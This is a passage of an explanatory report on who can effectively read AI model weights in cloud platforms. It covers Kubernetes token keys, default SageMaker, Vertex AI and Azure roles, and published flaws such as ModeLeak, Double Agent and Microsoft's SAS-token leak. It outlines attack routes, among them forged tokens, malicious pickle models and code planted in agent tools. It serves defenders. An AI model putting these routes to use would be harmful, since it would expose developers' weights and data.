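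At first, generally only the cluster could check these tokens. Kubernetes' *KEP-1393* (2018), a design document, proposed publishing the public keys in a standard format so that outside services could check the tokens too. The feature became stable in version 1.21, after testing with several large cloud providers. It lets a training pod identify itself to a cloud provider without a stored cloud password, which is safer than the long-lived keys described earlier. But the provider now depends on the cluster's private key, and someone who copies that key can forge a token for any service account in the cluster. If a cloud role that reads the weights accepts tokens from that account, the forged token should work as well as a real one.

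The private key is normally stored in a file. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-740* (2019), the API server, the program that manages the cluster, loads the key from disk when it starts. Anyone with privileged access to the server's files could copy it. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has had a stable alternative in which a separate service, such as a hardware security module, signs the tokens and never releases the key. This adds about a millisecond per token, plus the time the signer takes. An intruder who controls the API server might still be able to request signatures, but only until the developer removes the intruder from the server.

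Changing the key regularly also limits how long a stolen copy works. Microsoft's managed Kubernetes clusters change theirs every three months, according to Microsoft Azure's *Service Account Key Rotation*, so a thief could still have weeks to use a copy.

Kubernetes has a separate permission to request tokens for existing service accounts. An attacker who holds it for the evaluation account can request a token instead of stealing the key.

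This route hardly applies to SageMaker, because AWS issues the execution roles' credentials itself and customers never hold the signing keys. The key involved in the Python toolkit's three flaws signs files, so a thief could use it to get altered code accepted but not to forge an identity.

### An example with 137 readers

Suppose the policy on a developer's weight bucket names three human administrators and five service identities, one each for training jobs, notebooks, the experiment tracker, the evaluation system and deployment. Anyone who reads the policy will see three people who can read the weights.

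The tracker serves files to 120 users. Among them are the 40 researchers who can launch training jobs or edit notebooks. Twelve people can change the evaluation code, and 4 of them are among those 40 researchers. Six others run deployment. To find the number of effective human readers, each person must count only once:

| Identity | People who can use it | How they use it | People not already counted |
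|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators' own accounts | 3 | Read the bucket directly | 3 |
| Experiment tracker | 120 | Request a file | 120 |
| Training jobs and notebooks | 40 | Launch a job or edit a notebook | 0 |
| Evaluation system | 12 | Change its code | 8 |
| Deployment | 6 | Run its software | 6 |

3 + 120 + 8 + 6 = 137

The tracker accounts for most of this. It can keep its records without being able to open the weights, so the developer might take away its read right. The 40 researchers still have access through jobs and notebooks, but the other 80 tracker users lose theirs:

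3 + 40 + 8 + 6 = 57

The order of such changes matters. If the developer had first removed the read right from the training and notebook identities, the number would have stayed at 137, because the same 40 researchers could still download the weights from the tracker. After the tracker loses its access, removing the read right from jobs and notebooks lowers the number to 3 + 12 + 6 = 21. Without that right, however, the training jobs could not restart from a checkpoint, so the developer would need another way to separate the researchers from the training identity.

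Role passing could also undo the improvement. Suppose the notebook role follows AWS's sample policy, which lets it pass any role to SageMaker, and the evaluation system also runs on SageMaker. All 40 researchers could then start a job under the evaluation role, and the number would go back up to 57 even though the bucket's policy hadn't changed.

The figure of 120 for the tracker is based on every user being able to open every file, as in MLflow's default set-up. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes how administrators can restrict users after switching on authentication. If the tracker allowed only 20 of the 80 non-researchers to open weights, there would be 77 effective readers instead of 137. But this limit would not stop an intruder who took over the server.

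### What the count leaves out

The example counts people who control a service identity directly. Software can control one too. A scheduler may be able to launch training jobs, and an AI agent may be able to edit notebooks. Suppose a build system publishes the evaluation code, and 30 engineers who are not among the 137 can change the build system. They can put code into the evaluation job, which brings the number of effective readers to 167.

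A fuller count would treat the company as a network, with an arrow from A to B if A can run code as B or get B's credentials. The effective readers are all the people and programs with a chain of arrows leading to an identity that can read the bucket. The chain can be several steps long, and reading one policy won't reveal it.

Some security companies sell software that draws these maps. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) announces a product that covers more than 20 types of AWS resource and over 150 kinds of relationship between them. The services listed at launch include S3, Lambda and AWS's Kubernetes service, but not SageMaker, so the map would probably have missed Grzelak's notebook route. SpecterOps also points out that a role that trusts a whole account may in practice trust every principal in it, including those created later. A count can therefore go out of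 date even if nobody changes the role or the bucket.

Free tools also miss some routes. Datadog Security Labs' catalogue listed 65 escalation routes in December 2025, including 27 that no open-source tool Datadog evaluated could detect. A 2018 list had only 21 routes. AWS keeps adding services, which tend to bring new routes, so a clean scan is weak evidence that few identities can read a bucket.

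Routes through compromised software packages are even harder to count. A package in a notebook, evaluation or training job can use the role it runs under, so its maintainers and anyone who steals a maintainer's account have a possible route to the weights. These people may have no connection with the company, and they would not appear on any list of its employees or roles.

The count can also make the danger look greater than it is, because a possible route isn't always a likely one. Datadog Security Labs illustrates this with the permission to change a Lambda function's code. The permission gives an attacker nothing new unless

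- a function exists,
- the function has a role,
- the role can do something the attacker can't, and
- something runs the function after the change.

Other safeguards can close a route. For example, an organisation-wide rule might deny access to the bucket from outside the company's network, which would make copied credentials useless elsewhere.

The 137 people in the example face different obstacles. A tracker user only has to request a file. Someone who works on the evaluation code has to change it and wait for the next evaluation, and may need approval from a colleague, who might notice code that copies checkpoints. Anyone who stole one of these people's accounts would face the same obstacles as its owner.

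A developer could record these obstacles next to each name and start with the routes that have the fewest. In the example, that is again the tracker, whose 80 users outside the research group are the largest block of people with access. They can get the weights without changing any code, and most of them probably have no use for the files.

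## How much access do managed platforms grant by default?

In the last example, the developer chose which identities could read its weights. Many organisations leave that choice to their cloud provider. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's machine-learning platforms each supply an identity for notebooks and jobs to run under when someone first uses the platform. Until somebody changes that identity, its permissions determine which checkpoints they can open.

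Some of Amazon's and Google's default identities have been able to read every bucket in the customer's account or project. Microsoft's default covers a single storage account, but it relies on a shared key that ordinary data scientists can retrieve.

### Amazon SageMaker AI

SageMaker offers a quick setup for a single user and a longer one for organisations. According to Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, the quick setup automatically created an execution role that could read and write files in every bucket in the AWS account. Notebooks ran under this role, so a notebook user could open checkpoints stored in any of those buckets, even ones unrelated to SageMaker. An explicit deny on the bucket would have prevented this, as would encryption with a separate key that the role wasn't allowed to use.

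SentinelOne tested the role and downloaded bucket files that described how production systems were configured. The quick setup also gave notebooks internet access by default, so an intruder could have sent files straight out of the account.

An attacker might not need a notebook user's account. Aqua Security built a malicious model in the format of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When SageMaker loads such a model, it runs a Python file that comes with the model. A popular Hugging Face library has a setting that refuses code from downloaded models, but SageMaker's serving software ignores it, so users may think they have blocked the file when they haven't. In Aqua Security's test, the model's code ran under the default role and planted a backdoor in every bucket that held scripts for Glue, an AWS data-processing service. The code used the role's write permission to do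 this, and it could have used the role's read permission to copy the company's own models.

Two data-processing services, Glue and EMR, also had default roles with full access to S3. A role meant for cleaning data could therefore read the weights too. The source code for Ray, an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many machines, specifies the same access for the role Ray creates on AWS. Ray's security team had not answered Aqua Security when Aqua published its findings.

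AWS responded by limiting SageMaker's default role to the buckets that the setup process creates, narrowing the Glue and EMR roles, and emailing affected customers that they needed to fix their existing roles. In its statement, AWS said the services were "operating as expected" but also that changing the policies had resolved the issue.

The emails mattered because, as SentinelOne points out, the narrower policy applies only to new roles. A role created in an earlier quick setup can still read every bucket unless somebody has edited it.

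#### Access by name

SageMaker roles usually carry a second policy, called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. The quick setup attaches it, and so does AWS's console when an administrator creates an execution role by hand. According to AWS, this policy lets a role read, write and delete files only if the name of the bucket or the file contains "sagemaker" (in any of three capitalisations) or "aws-glue". For a role with only this policy, the results would look like this:

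| Bucket | File | Can the role read it? |
|---|---|---|
| sagemaker-team-outputs | run-12/model | Yes, because of the bucket's name |
| research-weights | sagemaker-test/model | Yes, because of the file's name |
| research-weights | run-12/model | No |

This is much narrower than access to every bucket, but a name is a poor guide to how sensitive a file is. A researcher who copies a checkpoint into a folder called "sagemaker-test" gives every role with this policy access to it, without changing any permissions.

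SageMaker's default bucket also has "sagemaker" in its name, and AWS's sample code saves the results of training jobs there. If several teams share an account and follow the sample, each team's role can read the other teams' models.

The policy also lets a role list the files in any bucket, which gives an intruder the inventory described earlier. SentinelOne also found that the policy lets a role read stored passwords and keys if their names start with "AmazonSageMaker-" or they carry a SageMaker tag. If one of those keys gives access to the bucket that holds the weights, the limit on file names no longer protects them.

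AWS itself calls the policy's permissions "fairly broad" and explains that they allow for anything a customer might want to do in SageMaker.

### Google's service agents

Google's platform, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, was called Vertex AI when researchers did the work described here. Customers keep their buckets in a project, roughly equivalent to an AWS account, but much of their machine-learning code runs in a separate "tenant project" that Google manages. Service agents connect the two. Google creates these identities and gives them permissions in the customer's project, so many customers may not know they exist.

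#### ModeLeak

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws in Vertex AI in *ModeLeak* (November 2024).

The first flaw involved custom training jobs, which run code that the user supplies. The researchers started a job and found their code running as an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. This agent could create, read, write and delete any storage bucket in the customer's project, and it could read all the tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The researchers needed only the permission to create custom jobs, because the platform attached the agent automatically. On SageMaker, someone who starts a job under a powerful role also needs permission to pass that role.

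The second flaw let one deployed model steal others. It worked in four steps:

1. The researchers altered a model so that it would give them control of the machine that served it.
2. They deployed the model. Its code ran in the tenant project under a service account for online predictions, which had read-only permissions.
3. With this account they listed the clusters that served the project's models, and downloaded the software images of models that other teams had deployed.
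4. They then read the tenant project's buckets, where the platform had put a copy of every deployed model.

These copies included adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. An adapter works only with its base model, but it contains the weights the customer paid to train. The export button in Google's console was disabled for fine-tuned language models, so an ordinary user could not have downloaded the adapters that way.

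The stolen copies were in Google's tenant project, so a customer could not have prevented this theft by restricting access to its own weight bucket. The attacker also would not have needed an account with the customer. Unit 42 suggested that an attacker could put a poisoned model in a public repository and wait for an engineer to deploy it.

Google fixed both flaws before Unit 42 published.

#### The 2026 findings

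In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson of XM Cyber, another security company, published *Double Agent*, which describes two more routes to Google's service agents.

One route began with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only. If a project had a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, Google's console showed viewers a link that opened a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. From there a viewer could get the credentials of the Custom Code Service Agent. Google had limited the scope of those credentials, so a viewer could not use them to change permissions but could read and write storage buckets.

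This was the same service agent as in ModeLeak. Google's 2024 changes evidently did not remove the agent's access to the project's storage.

The other route went through Agent Engine, a service that runs AI agents for customers. An agent has tools, which are pieces of code it can call, for instance to convert currencies. Someone with permission to update an agent could put other code into a tool. That code ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which could list and read every bucket in the project, along with users' chat sessions and the agents' stored memories. The person updating the agent didn't need any storage permission.

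Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to make a fix.

Later in 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a similar attack on Agent Engine. The researchers deployed a malicious agent, took the same service agent's credentials and could read all the storage in the customer's project. The credentials also gave access to private Google repositories that held Agent Engine's software. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering that software, so a thief could not have attacked other customers by changing it.

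This time Google changed its process for deploying agents and revised its documentation to explain which identities the platform uses. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs.

#### What Google's defaults are now

According to Google Cloud, custom training jobs still run as the Custom Code Service Agent unless the customer specifies another account, and the platform's default service agent has access to Cloud Storage. Google Cloud's Chinese-language access control guide, *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, which uses the platform's old name, warns that a service agent's permissions may include read access to all the storage in the project.

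Default access for deployed models looks narrower. Google Cloud says the account can read the model's own files and tells customers not to rely on it for anything else. This advice does not guarantee that the account has no other access.

By default, a service agent can usually access only resources in its own project. In *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, Google Cloud tells customers to grant the service agent an extra role if it has to read a bucket in a different project. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to read a bucket of model weights in a separate project until someone grants that role.

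Google's advice to use custom service accounts works for training jobs and deployed models as well as for agents. A customer can choose a different account for each job, so many people can train models in one project without being able to read each other's files. But there are some limits:

- A project can have at most 20 of these accounts per region for each service. A company that wanted a separate account for each of 50 research projects in one region would need at least three Google projects.
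- Batch inference, which runs a model on a large set of stored inputs, still uses Google's service agent to reach storage, even if the customer has supplied another account.
- To use a custom account for a deployed model, the customer must make Google's service agent an administrator of that account. This creates another identity that the customer has to protect.

### Azure Machine Learning

Each Azure Machine Learning workspace has a default storage account, which can hold many containers of files. According to Microsoft, the workspace uses a shared key to access this storage, and anyone who has the key and can connect to the storage account can access the data.

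A job reaches its data through a datastore, which is a saved connection to storage. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* explains how a job in the current version chooses its identity:

1. If the datastore has a saved credential, such as the shared key, the job uses that.
2. If it has none, and the job's settings ask for the identity of the person who submitted it, the job uses that person's permissions.
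3. Otherwise, the job uses the managed identity of the machines it runs on.

The saved credential takes priority even if the job is configured to use the user's identity. Every job could therefore read the same files with the same key, even when an administrator has given each researcher different permissions.

The key is also fairly easy to get. Azure keeps it in a vault, but Microsoft lists three built-in roles that can retrieve datastore credentials, including the standard role for data scientists. A researcher could use the key outside the workspace. The storage log would then be less useful, since a shared key doesn't identify who used it.

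Azure's default covers less storage than SageMaker's old role did, because the key opens only one of the customer's storage accounts. But several workspaces can share that account. Azure has an option that restricts each workspace's identity to its own containers, but it is off by default for standard workspaces, and customers can turn it on only when creating the workspace.

#### Using identities instead of the key

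Customers can switch a workspace from the shared key to identity-based access. They also have to block the key on the storage account itself, because an account accepts shared keys until someone disables them, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*.

After the switch, jobs use either the submitter's identity or the machines' managed identity. A job that uses the submitter's identity can read only what that person could already read, and the storage log records who that person was. Microsoft recommends the machines' identity for training jobs and notes that data scientists then don't need their own access to the data. This is only a small improvement for weights, because anyone who can submit a job to those machines can still effectively read them.

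#### Code that runs as its creator

Orca Security, which also sells cloud security software, found two further problems with Azure's defaults. Azure kept the scripts for each pipeline step in the workspace's storage account. Someone with only write access to that storage could replace a script, and the next scheduled run would execute the new code with the job's identity.

The other problem was single sign-on, which was on by default for compute instances (machines users create for notebooks and jobs). It let code on the machine act as the machine's creator. In Orca Security's test, that person was an owner of the whole Azure subscription, and the researcher's code used those rights to make a low-privilege account an owner too. An owner can grant access to any storage in the subscription, including storage unrelated to machine learning.

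Microsoft replied that this was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machines. But it changed scheduled jobs to run from a saved snapshot of the code, which someone with storage access can't alter afterwards. It also promised to turn single sign-on off by default in a future version. Until customers know that their own machines have the new default, it would be safer to check the setting on each one.

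### Comparing the defaults

The table shows what each identity can read by default. The entries for Google's service agents draw on Google's current documentation and the 2026 research.

| Platform and use | Default identity | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker, older quick setup | Execution role | Every bucket in the account |
| SageMaker, newer quick setup | Execution role | Buckets created during setup, plus files that match by name |
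| SageMaker, role created in the console | Execution role | Files that match by name |
| Google, custom training | Custom Code Service Agent | Every bucket in the project |
| Google, Agent Engine | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | Every bucket in the project, unless the newer deployment process or the customer supplies a different identity |
| Google, deployed model | Google-managed service account | The model's own files, according to Google |
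| Azure Machine Learning, job | Shared key | The workspace's default storage account |

These defaults mainly endanger weights stored alongside everyday research work. Most of them would not expose weights kept in a separate AWS account, Google project or Azure storage account. But even if a large AI developer is careful about its main training runs, a researcher there may copy a checkpoint into an ordinary workspace to try something out.

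### How many organisations keep the defaults?

The best-known figures come from Tenable, which sells software for finding excessive permissions. Its *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook machine with root access, which is the default. As explained earlier, removing root access does little to protect the weights, so this figure mostly shows that customers keep default settings.

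The more relevant figure in Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments* is for Google. Of the organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, Google's notebook service, 77% had at least one notebook running under the default service account of Compute Engine, Google's service for renting machines. Tenable considers this account overprivileged. It compares the problem to Jenga, because providers build new services on top of older ones and the new services inherit the old defaults.

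An organisation with 200 notebooks would count towards the 77% even if it had corrected 199 of them, because the figure includes any organisation with at least one uncorrected notebook. It also doesn't show whether the same project contained any valuable models.

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that 18% of organisations had AWS roles that AI services could assume and whose excess permissions Tenable rated critical or high. This is probably the most useful figure, because it concerns the service identities. If the denominator includes organisations that use no AWS AI services, the share among those that do would be higher. SC Media reported that 18% of organisations gave AI services administrative privileges, which is a stronger claim than Tenable's. SC Media describes the data as anonymised telemetry from public cloud and business systems, presumably those of Tenable's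 customers, who may not be typical.

Another figure from the same research is too ambiguous to use. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* reports that 52% of non-human identities have critical excess permissions, but a Tenable manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of *organisations* had such identities. At a company with 1,000 service identities, the first version would suggest that about 520 have these permissions, while the second could mean that only one does.

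The same manager said that 49% of identities with critical permissions had been dormant for at least 90 days. Abandoned service accounts are probably part of the reason.

In a Tenable survey, 59% of respondents ranked insecure identities and risky permissions as their biggest cloud security risk, and 31% listed excessive permissions among the causes of their breaches. The survey recorded the opinions of security staff and didn't measure actual permissions.

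None of these figures measures how many identities can read model weights, and they come from a company that benefits if customers think the problem is serious. Aqua Security, Palo Alto Networks, XM Cyber, Orca Security and SentinelOne, which did the technical research, have the same incentive because they all sell security products. But their findings are easier to trust than the percentages, because anyone with a cloud account can create one of these default identities and check its permissions, and because all three providers changed something after researchers contacted them.

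### Why are the defaults so broad?

The main argument for broad defaults is that the platform works immediately. A provider can't know which buckets a new customer will use. If the default role is too narrow, a researcher's first attempt to open a file fails with an "access denied" message, and the researcher has to find an administrator to fix it. Some researchers would paste a long-lived key into the notebook instead, which could be worse than a broad role with temporary credentials. Aqua Security found the same motive in open-source projects, whose developers often grant broad access so that nothing breaks and users don't have to select buckets.

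Narrower access also takes work to maintain. Microsoft lists eleven situations, from labelling data to browsing files, in which a customer may need to assign extra roles after blocking the shared key. With the key blocked, one way of packaging models isn't supported. A student whose account contains a single experiment would get almost no benefit from this work.

A role that is too narrow causes an error, usually on the first day, and somebody fixes it, but a role that is too broad causes no errors, so it can stay in place for years while the contents of the account change. A company might run the quick setup for a small trial in 2023 and store its most valuable model in the same account in 2026, where the old role could read it. The person who clicked through the setup may never have been responsible for protecting weights.

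Amazon's fix suggests that much of the convenience doesn't depend on broad access. SageMaker's newer default role can read the buckets that the setup process creates, so a first notebook can still load and save files. A customer who wants to use an existing bucket has to name it anyway, and the platform could then ask for permission to read only that bucket. The request would still have to wait if the user lacked the authority to approve it.

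## How do shared-access tokens expose AI research storage?

Anyone who has the shared key to an Azure Machine Learning workspace's storage can also use it to sign links to the files and send those links to other people. Microsoft calls such a link a shared access signature (SAS), and the signed settings at the end of it a SAS token. The links are convenient because the recipient doesn't need an Azure account. In 2020 a Microsoft researcher put one in a public code repository, and it exposed a private storage account to the internet for nearly three years.

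### What a SAS token contains

A SAS link is the address of some stored data followed by a list of settings. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the main settings are:

- the scope, such as one file, one directory or a whole container
- the permissions, with one letter for each right, such as read, write, delete or list
- the expiry time, and optionally a start time
- an optional range of network addresses that may use the link
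- the signature

The signature prevents a recipient from editing the rest. The software that makes the token joins the settings into one text and uses a secret key to compute a short code from it:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, settings)

When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the recipient has changed "read" to "write" or moved the expiry date, the two codes differ and the request fails. If the codes match, Azure permits whatever the settings allow. It normally doesn't check who is making the request, and it doesn't need to have seen the token before.

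Microsoft's example shared-access token lets its holder read and write one file for eight hours from any of 11 network addresses. The address limit is less useful for training jobs, because requests from the storage account's own Azure region travel over private addresses, and a token restricted to public addresses fails for those requests.

### The three kinds of token

Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three kinds of shared access signature (SAS), which differ mainly in the key used to sign them. An account SAS and a service SAS are both signed with the account key. A user delegation SAS is signed with a temporary key that Azure issues to someone who has signed in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system.

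| Kind | What it can cover | Longest life | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | A whole storage account | No limit by default | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS | Data in one storage service, such as a container of files | No limit by default | Change its stored access policy, if it has one; otherwise replace the account key |
| User delegation SAS | A container or files in it | Seven days | Revoke the creator's temporary keys, or remove the creator's own access |

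An account SAS is the broadest type of shared access signature (SAS). It can cover several storage services at once and let its holder delete whole containers, according to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*.

A service SAS can refer to a stored access policy, a set of limits that Azure keeps with the container. An administrator can delete the policy to revoke the tokens that refer to it without affecting other tokens. The other two kinds of SAS don't support these policies.

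A user delegation SAS can't grant more access than its creator has. If a researcher with only read access signs a token for reading and writing, its holder can only read. Azure checks the creator's permissions whenever someone uses the token, so removing those permissions also disables the token, though this may take some time because Azure caches permissions.

### Why administrators can't list the tokens

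When someone creates an account SAS in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the token on that person's computer. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, Azure has no record of the signing, and administrators can't look up the finished token. reza-7641 (2021) asked in *Azure sas listaccess* for a list of a container's tokens, and a Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure doesn't store them.

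An administrator can block people from fetching the account key, but anyone who already has a copy can sign any number of tokens without contacting Azure again. An intruder who has the key for one afternoon could sign a token that works for ten years. TechRepublic's *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data* cites a Microsoft warning from September 2023 that attackers may create powerful, long-lived SAS tokens to keep their access.

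Revoking an account SAS is disruptive because the only way to do it is to invalidate the account key that signed it. Suppose a research team has used one key to sign 60 SAS links, some for outside collaborators and some for evaluation jobs in another cloud. If one link leaks and an administrator replaces the key, the other 59 links stop working too. So does any Azure Machine Learning workspace that relies on the old key, until somebody updates its saved copy. The administrator can't warn the people affected unless the team kept its own list of links.

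Every storage account has two keys, so a team could partly avoid the problem by signing outside links with one and using the other internally. A leaked outside link would then not force the team to interrupt its own jobs.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak

Microsoft's AI research division published a GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer, which offered code and models for image recognition. Its instructions included a SAS link for downloading the models. The link was an account SAS that gave full control of the entire storage account, when it should have covered only those models. Anyone with the link could overwrite and delete files as well as read them.

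The link first appeared in the repository on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. Its expiry made somebody look at the link again, and on 6 October 2021 that person extended it by thirty years, to 6 October 2051. They must have signed a new token to do this, because the signature covers the expiry date.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. Besides the public models, the account contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups held passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The account's settings showed it as private because Azure doesn't count a SAS link as public access.

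Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. Both companies published their accounts on 18 September. Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. When TechTarget asked whether anyone besides Wiz had taken data, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that the investigation "did not identify any other unintended access" (*Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*). This is only moderately reassuring, because Azure doesn't keep detailed records of SAS requests unless someone has turned on logging for the account, and Microsoft did not say whether anyone had.

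Neither company mentioned unreleased model weights among the exposed files, but a checkpoint in that account would have been as easy to download as the backups. Copying all 38 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half days, though a thief who wanted only one model might need just minutes.

### Was the feature or the user at fault?

Microsoft (2023) blamed the way its employee used the token. It found no vulnerability in Azure Storage or the SAS feature, and said people should create and handle SAS tokens properly, like any other secret. It recommended that tokens cover as few files as possible, grant only the necessary rights and expire within an hour.

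Wiz put more of the blame on the feature. It concluded that account SAS tokens are unsafe for sharing files outside a company, because nobody can keep track of them and they can last effectively forever. It advised customers to consider these tokens as sensitive as the account key. Wiz sells software that looks for these tokens, so it benefits if customers agree.

Microsoft is right that Azure worked as designed. A read-only token limited to the model files would have exposed nothing private. But Microsoft's experience supports Wiz's point that these mistakes are hard to notice. Microsoft regularly rescans its organisations' public repositories for leaked secrets, and the scanner had detected this link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Azure keeps no list of these tokens, so the security team had no other simple way to find it.

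The one-hour limit also doesn't suit the researchers' purpose, because a download link in a public repository has to work for somebody who reads the instructions next year. Wiz suggested keeping public files in a separate storage account, which seems a better solution. Even a carelessly configured link would then expose only files that the researchers meant to publish, although outsiders might still be able to change those files.

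### What an attacker could do with write access

The repository told users to download a model file and load it with a script. According to Wiz, the file used Python's pickle format, which can store instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. Anyone with the link could therefore have replaced a model with one that ran malicious code on the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's repository. Neither company reported that anyone had done so.

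This danger is separate from the exposure of private files. Even if the storage account had held only public models, which are harmless to read, overwriting them could have done harm.

Write access to one company's files can also lead to read access at another. If another developer's evaluation job loads the altered model, the malicious code gets that job's permissions, as in Aqua Security's test on SageMaker. Holmes reports in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that Wiz researchers similarly uploaded a model containing malicious code to Hugging Face and could then view and edit customers' private models.

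Trend Micro, another security company, described a second Microsoft case, in which overly permissive SAS tokens would have let an attacker replace the published releases of PC Manager, a maintenance program for Windows. Microsoft responded with guidance under which researchers may not use a token they find to open other people's data and should report a suspicious token without trying it. This protects the data but prevents outsiders who follow the rules from measuring a leak as Wiz did in 2023.

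A read-only token prevents tampering through the link. The developer can also publish a checksum in the code repository, which a storage token can't alter, so that users can check that a file is unchanged. A file format that holds only numbers would stop the pickle attack, but someone with write access could still replace the weights with ones that behave differently.

### What has Microsoft changed since?

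After the leak, Microsoft extended its scanner for public code on GitHub. The scanner already flagged SAS links to especially sensitive files, such as private keys, and now also flags links with excessive permissions or very late expiry dates.

Storage administrators can limit how long tokens last. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, they set a maximum period and choose whether to log or block requests that use tokens exceeding it. The default is to allow these requests and log the violation, if logging is set up. Microsoft suggests starting with logging, and strongly recommends blocking to ensure that overlong tokens stop working.

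The block has some exceptions, including service SAS tokens with a stored access policy. On some storage accounts, an administrator also has to replace both account keys before setting a maximum. Replacing the keys would break every existing token signed with them, so a team with many links in use might put it off.

Administrators can also block the storage account's shared key, which Microsoft now recommends. According to Microsoft, this disables every account SAS and service SAS but leaves user delegation tokens working.

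*Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (2026), by Microsoft employee ellievail, announced a preview of a token that works only for one named user or program. The holder must present the token and also sign in as that identity. A thief who copied a link containing the token from a chat message could not use it without also taking over the recipient's account.

The table applies these options to a link like the one Microsoft leaked.

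| Option | Is it on by default? | Effect on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum period, with logging | No | It keeps working, and the log notes the breach |
| Maximum period, with blocking | No | It fails |
| Shared key disabled | No | It fails |
| User delegation SAS instead | No, the creator chooses | It stops working within seven days |
| SAS for one named identity instead | No, the creator chooses | Only that identity can use it |
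| Anonymous access disabled | Yes, for new accounts | None |

The last row describes a default that Microsoft did change, in a rollout that began in August 2023. The change prevents people from opening files without a credential, but it would not have stopped this leak because a SAS token is a credential.

On a storage account with default settings, a researcher could therefore still create much the same token today. Microsoft imposes no maximum lifetime on tokens signed with the account key. The safer options have improved a lot since 2020, but either an administrator has to turn them on or the person sharing the file has to choose them.

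A research team could probably do most of its sharing with the safer kinds of token. Collaborators can receive a token for their own identity, and a job that needs a checkpoint for an afternoon can use a user delegation SAS. Public downloads are the main difficulty because no short-lived or personal token suits them. For these, allowing anonymous read access to a separate storage account would be safer than a long-lived signed link, since it grants no write access.

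### Leaked Hugging Face tokens and other AI keys

The problem extends beyond Azure's tokens. A Hugging Face access token is also a bearer credential and can open private models. Developers paste these tokens into code because the program then works straight away, which is also why Microsoft's researchers published a link.

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, describes the case most relevant to model weights. Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, excluding the few with no GitHub presence. It looked in places that ordinary scanners often miss, including employees' personal repositories and deleted copies of projects. At one unnamed company, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees' keys for Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker, exposed the training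 data for many private models.

Wiz found at least one working secret at 65% of the companies it examined. Like Tenable's percentages, this figure includes companies whose leaked keys gave access to very little, so the single Microsoft case is more informative. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply, so Microsoft's response within two days may be better than average.

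#### How many leaked keys work?

The largest counts come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets. In 2025, it found over 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys in public GitHub code, about the same as the year before. It found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services of all kinds, an increase of 81%. The company also says in its press release that efforts to fix leaks are not keeping up (GitGuardian, 2026).

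These figures do not show how many private models someone could have opened. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, treats GitGuardian's count for the previous year only as evidence that many exposed credentials exist. That seems the right way to read the newer count too.

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites and tested the keys it found for 14 services. Of 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, 181 (17%) worked. Most of the others were in the right format, but their owners had already revoked or replaced them. At the same rate, about 23,000 of the 130,000 Hugging Face leaks on GitHub would work. This is a rough estimate, because keys on GitHub may stay valid for more or less time than keys on websites, and the same key can leak more than once.

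The harm from an exposed key also depends on what it opens. A thief with an OpenAI key can run up a bill on the owner's account but can't access OpenAI's weights. A cloud key might open a weight bucket, depending on its permissions. Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys across 14 services, including 283 for AWS and 73 for Azure. The working keys had been exposed for an average of 12 months. After the researchers emailed the owners, about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks, which suggests that many keys stay exposed because nobody has noticed them.

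#### Keys that spread between projects

Leaked tokens can also spread when people reuse software. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public AI apps on Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 3,418 different leaked tokens, 125 of which were Hugging Face keys. One belonged to Replicate's official Hugging Face account. Replicate's staff had left it in the software image of one of their own apps, and it also appeared in the images of 76 other apps. Deleting the token from the original image would have left it in the others, so only revoking it could have made them all safe.

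Some apps leak secrets even though their developers follow the platform's advice to keep secrets out of the code. The app reads the secret when it runs, then writes it to a log that anyone can open. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps that might do this and checked 500 of them by hand. They confirmed 94 leaks, which would mean about 176 among all 936 if the sample was typical.

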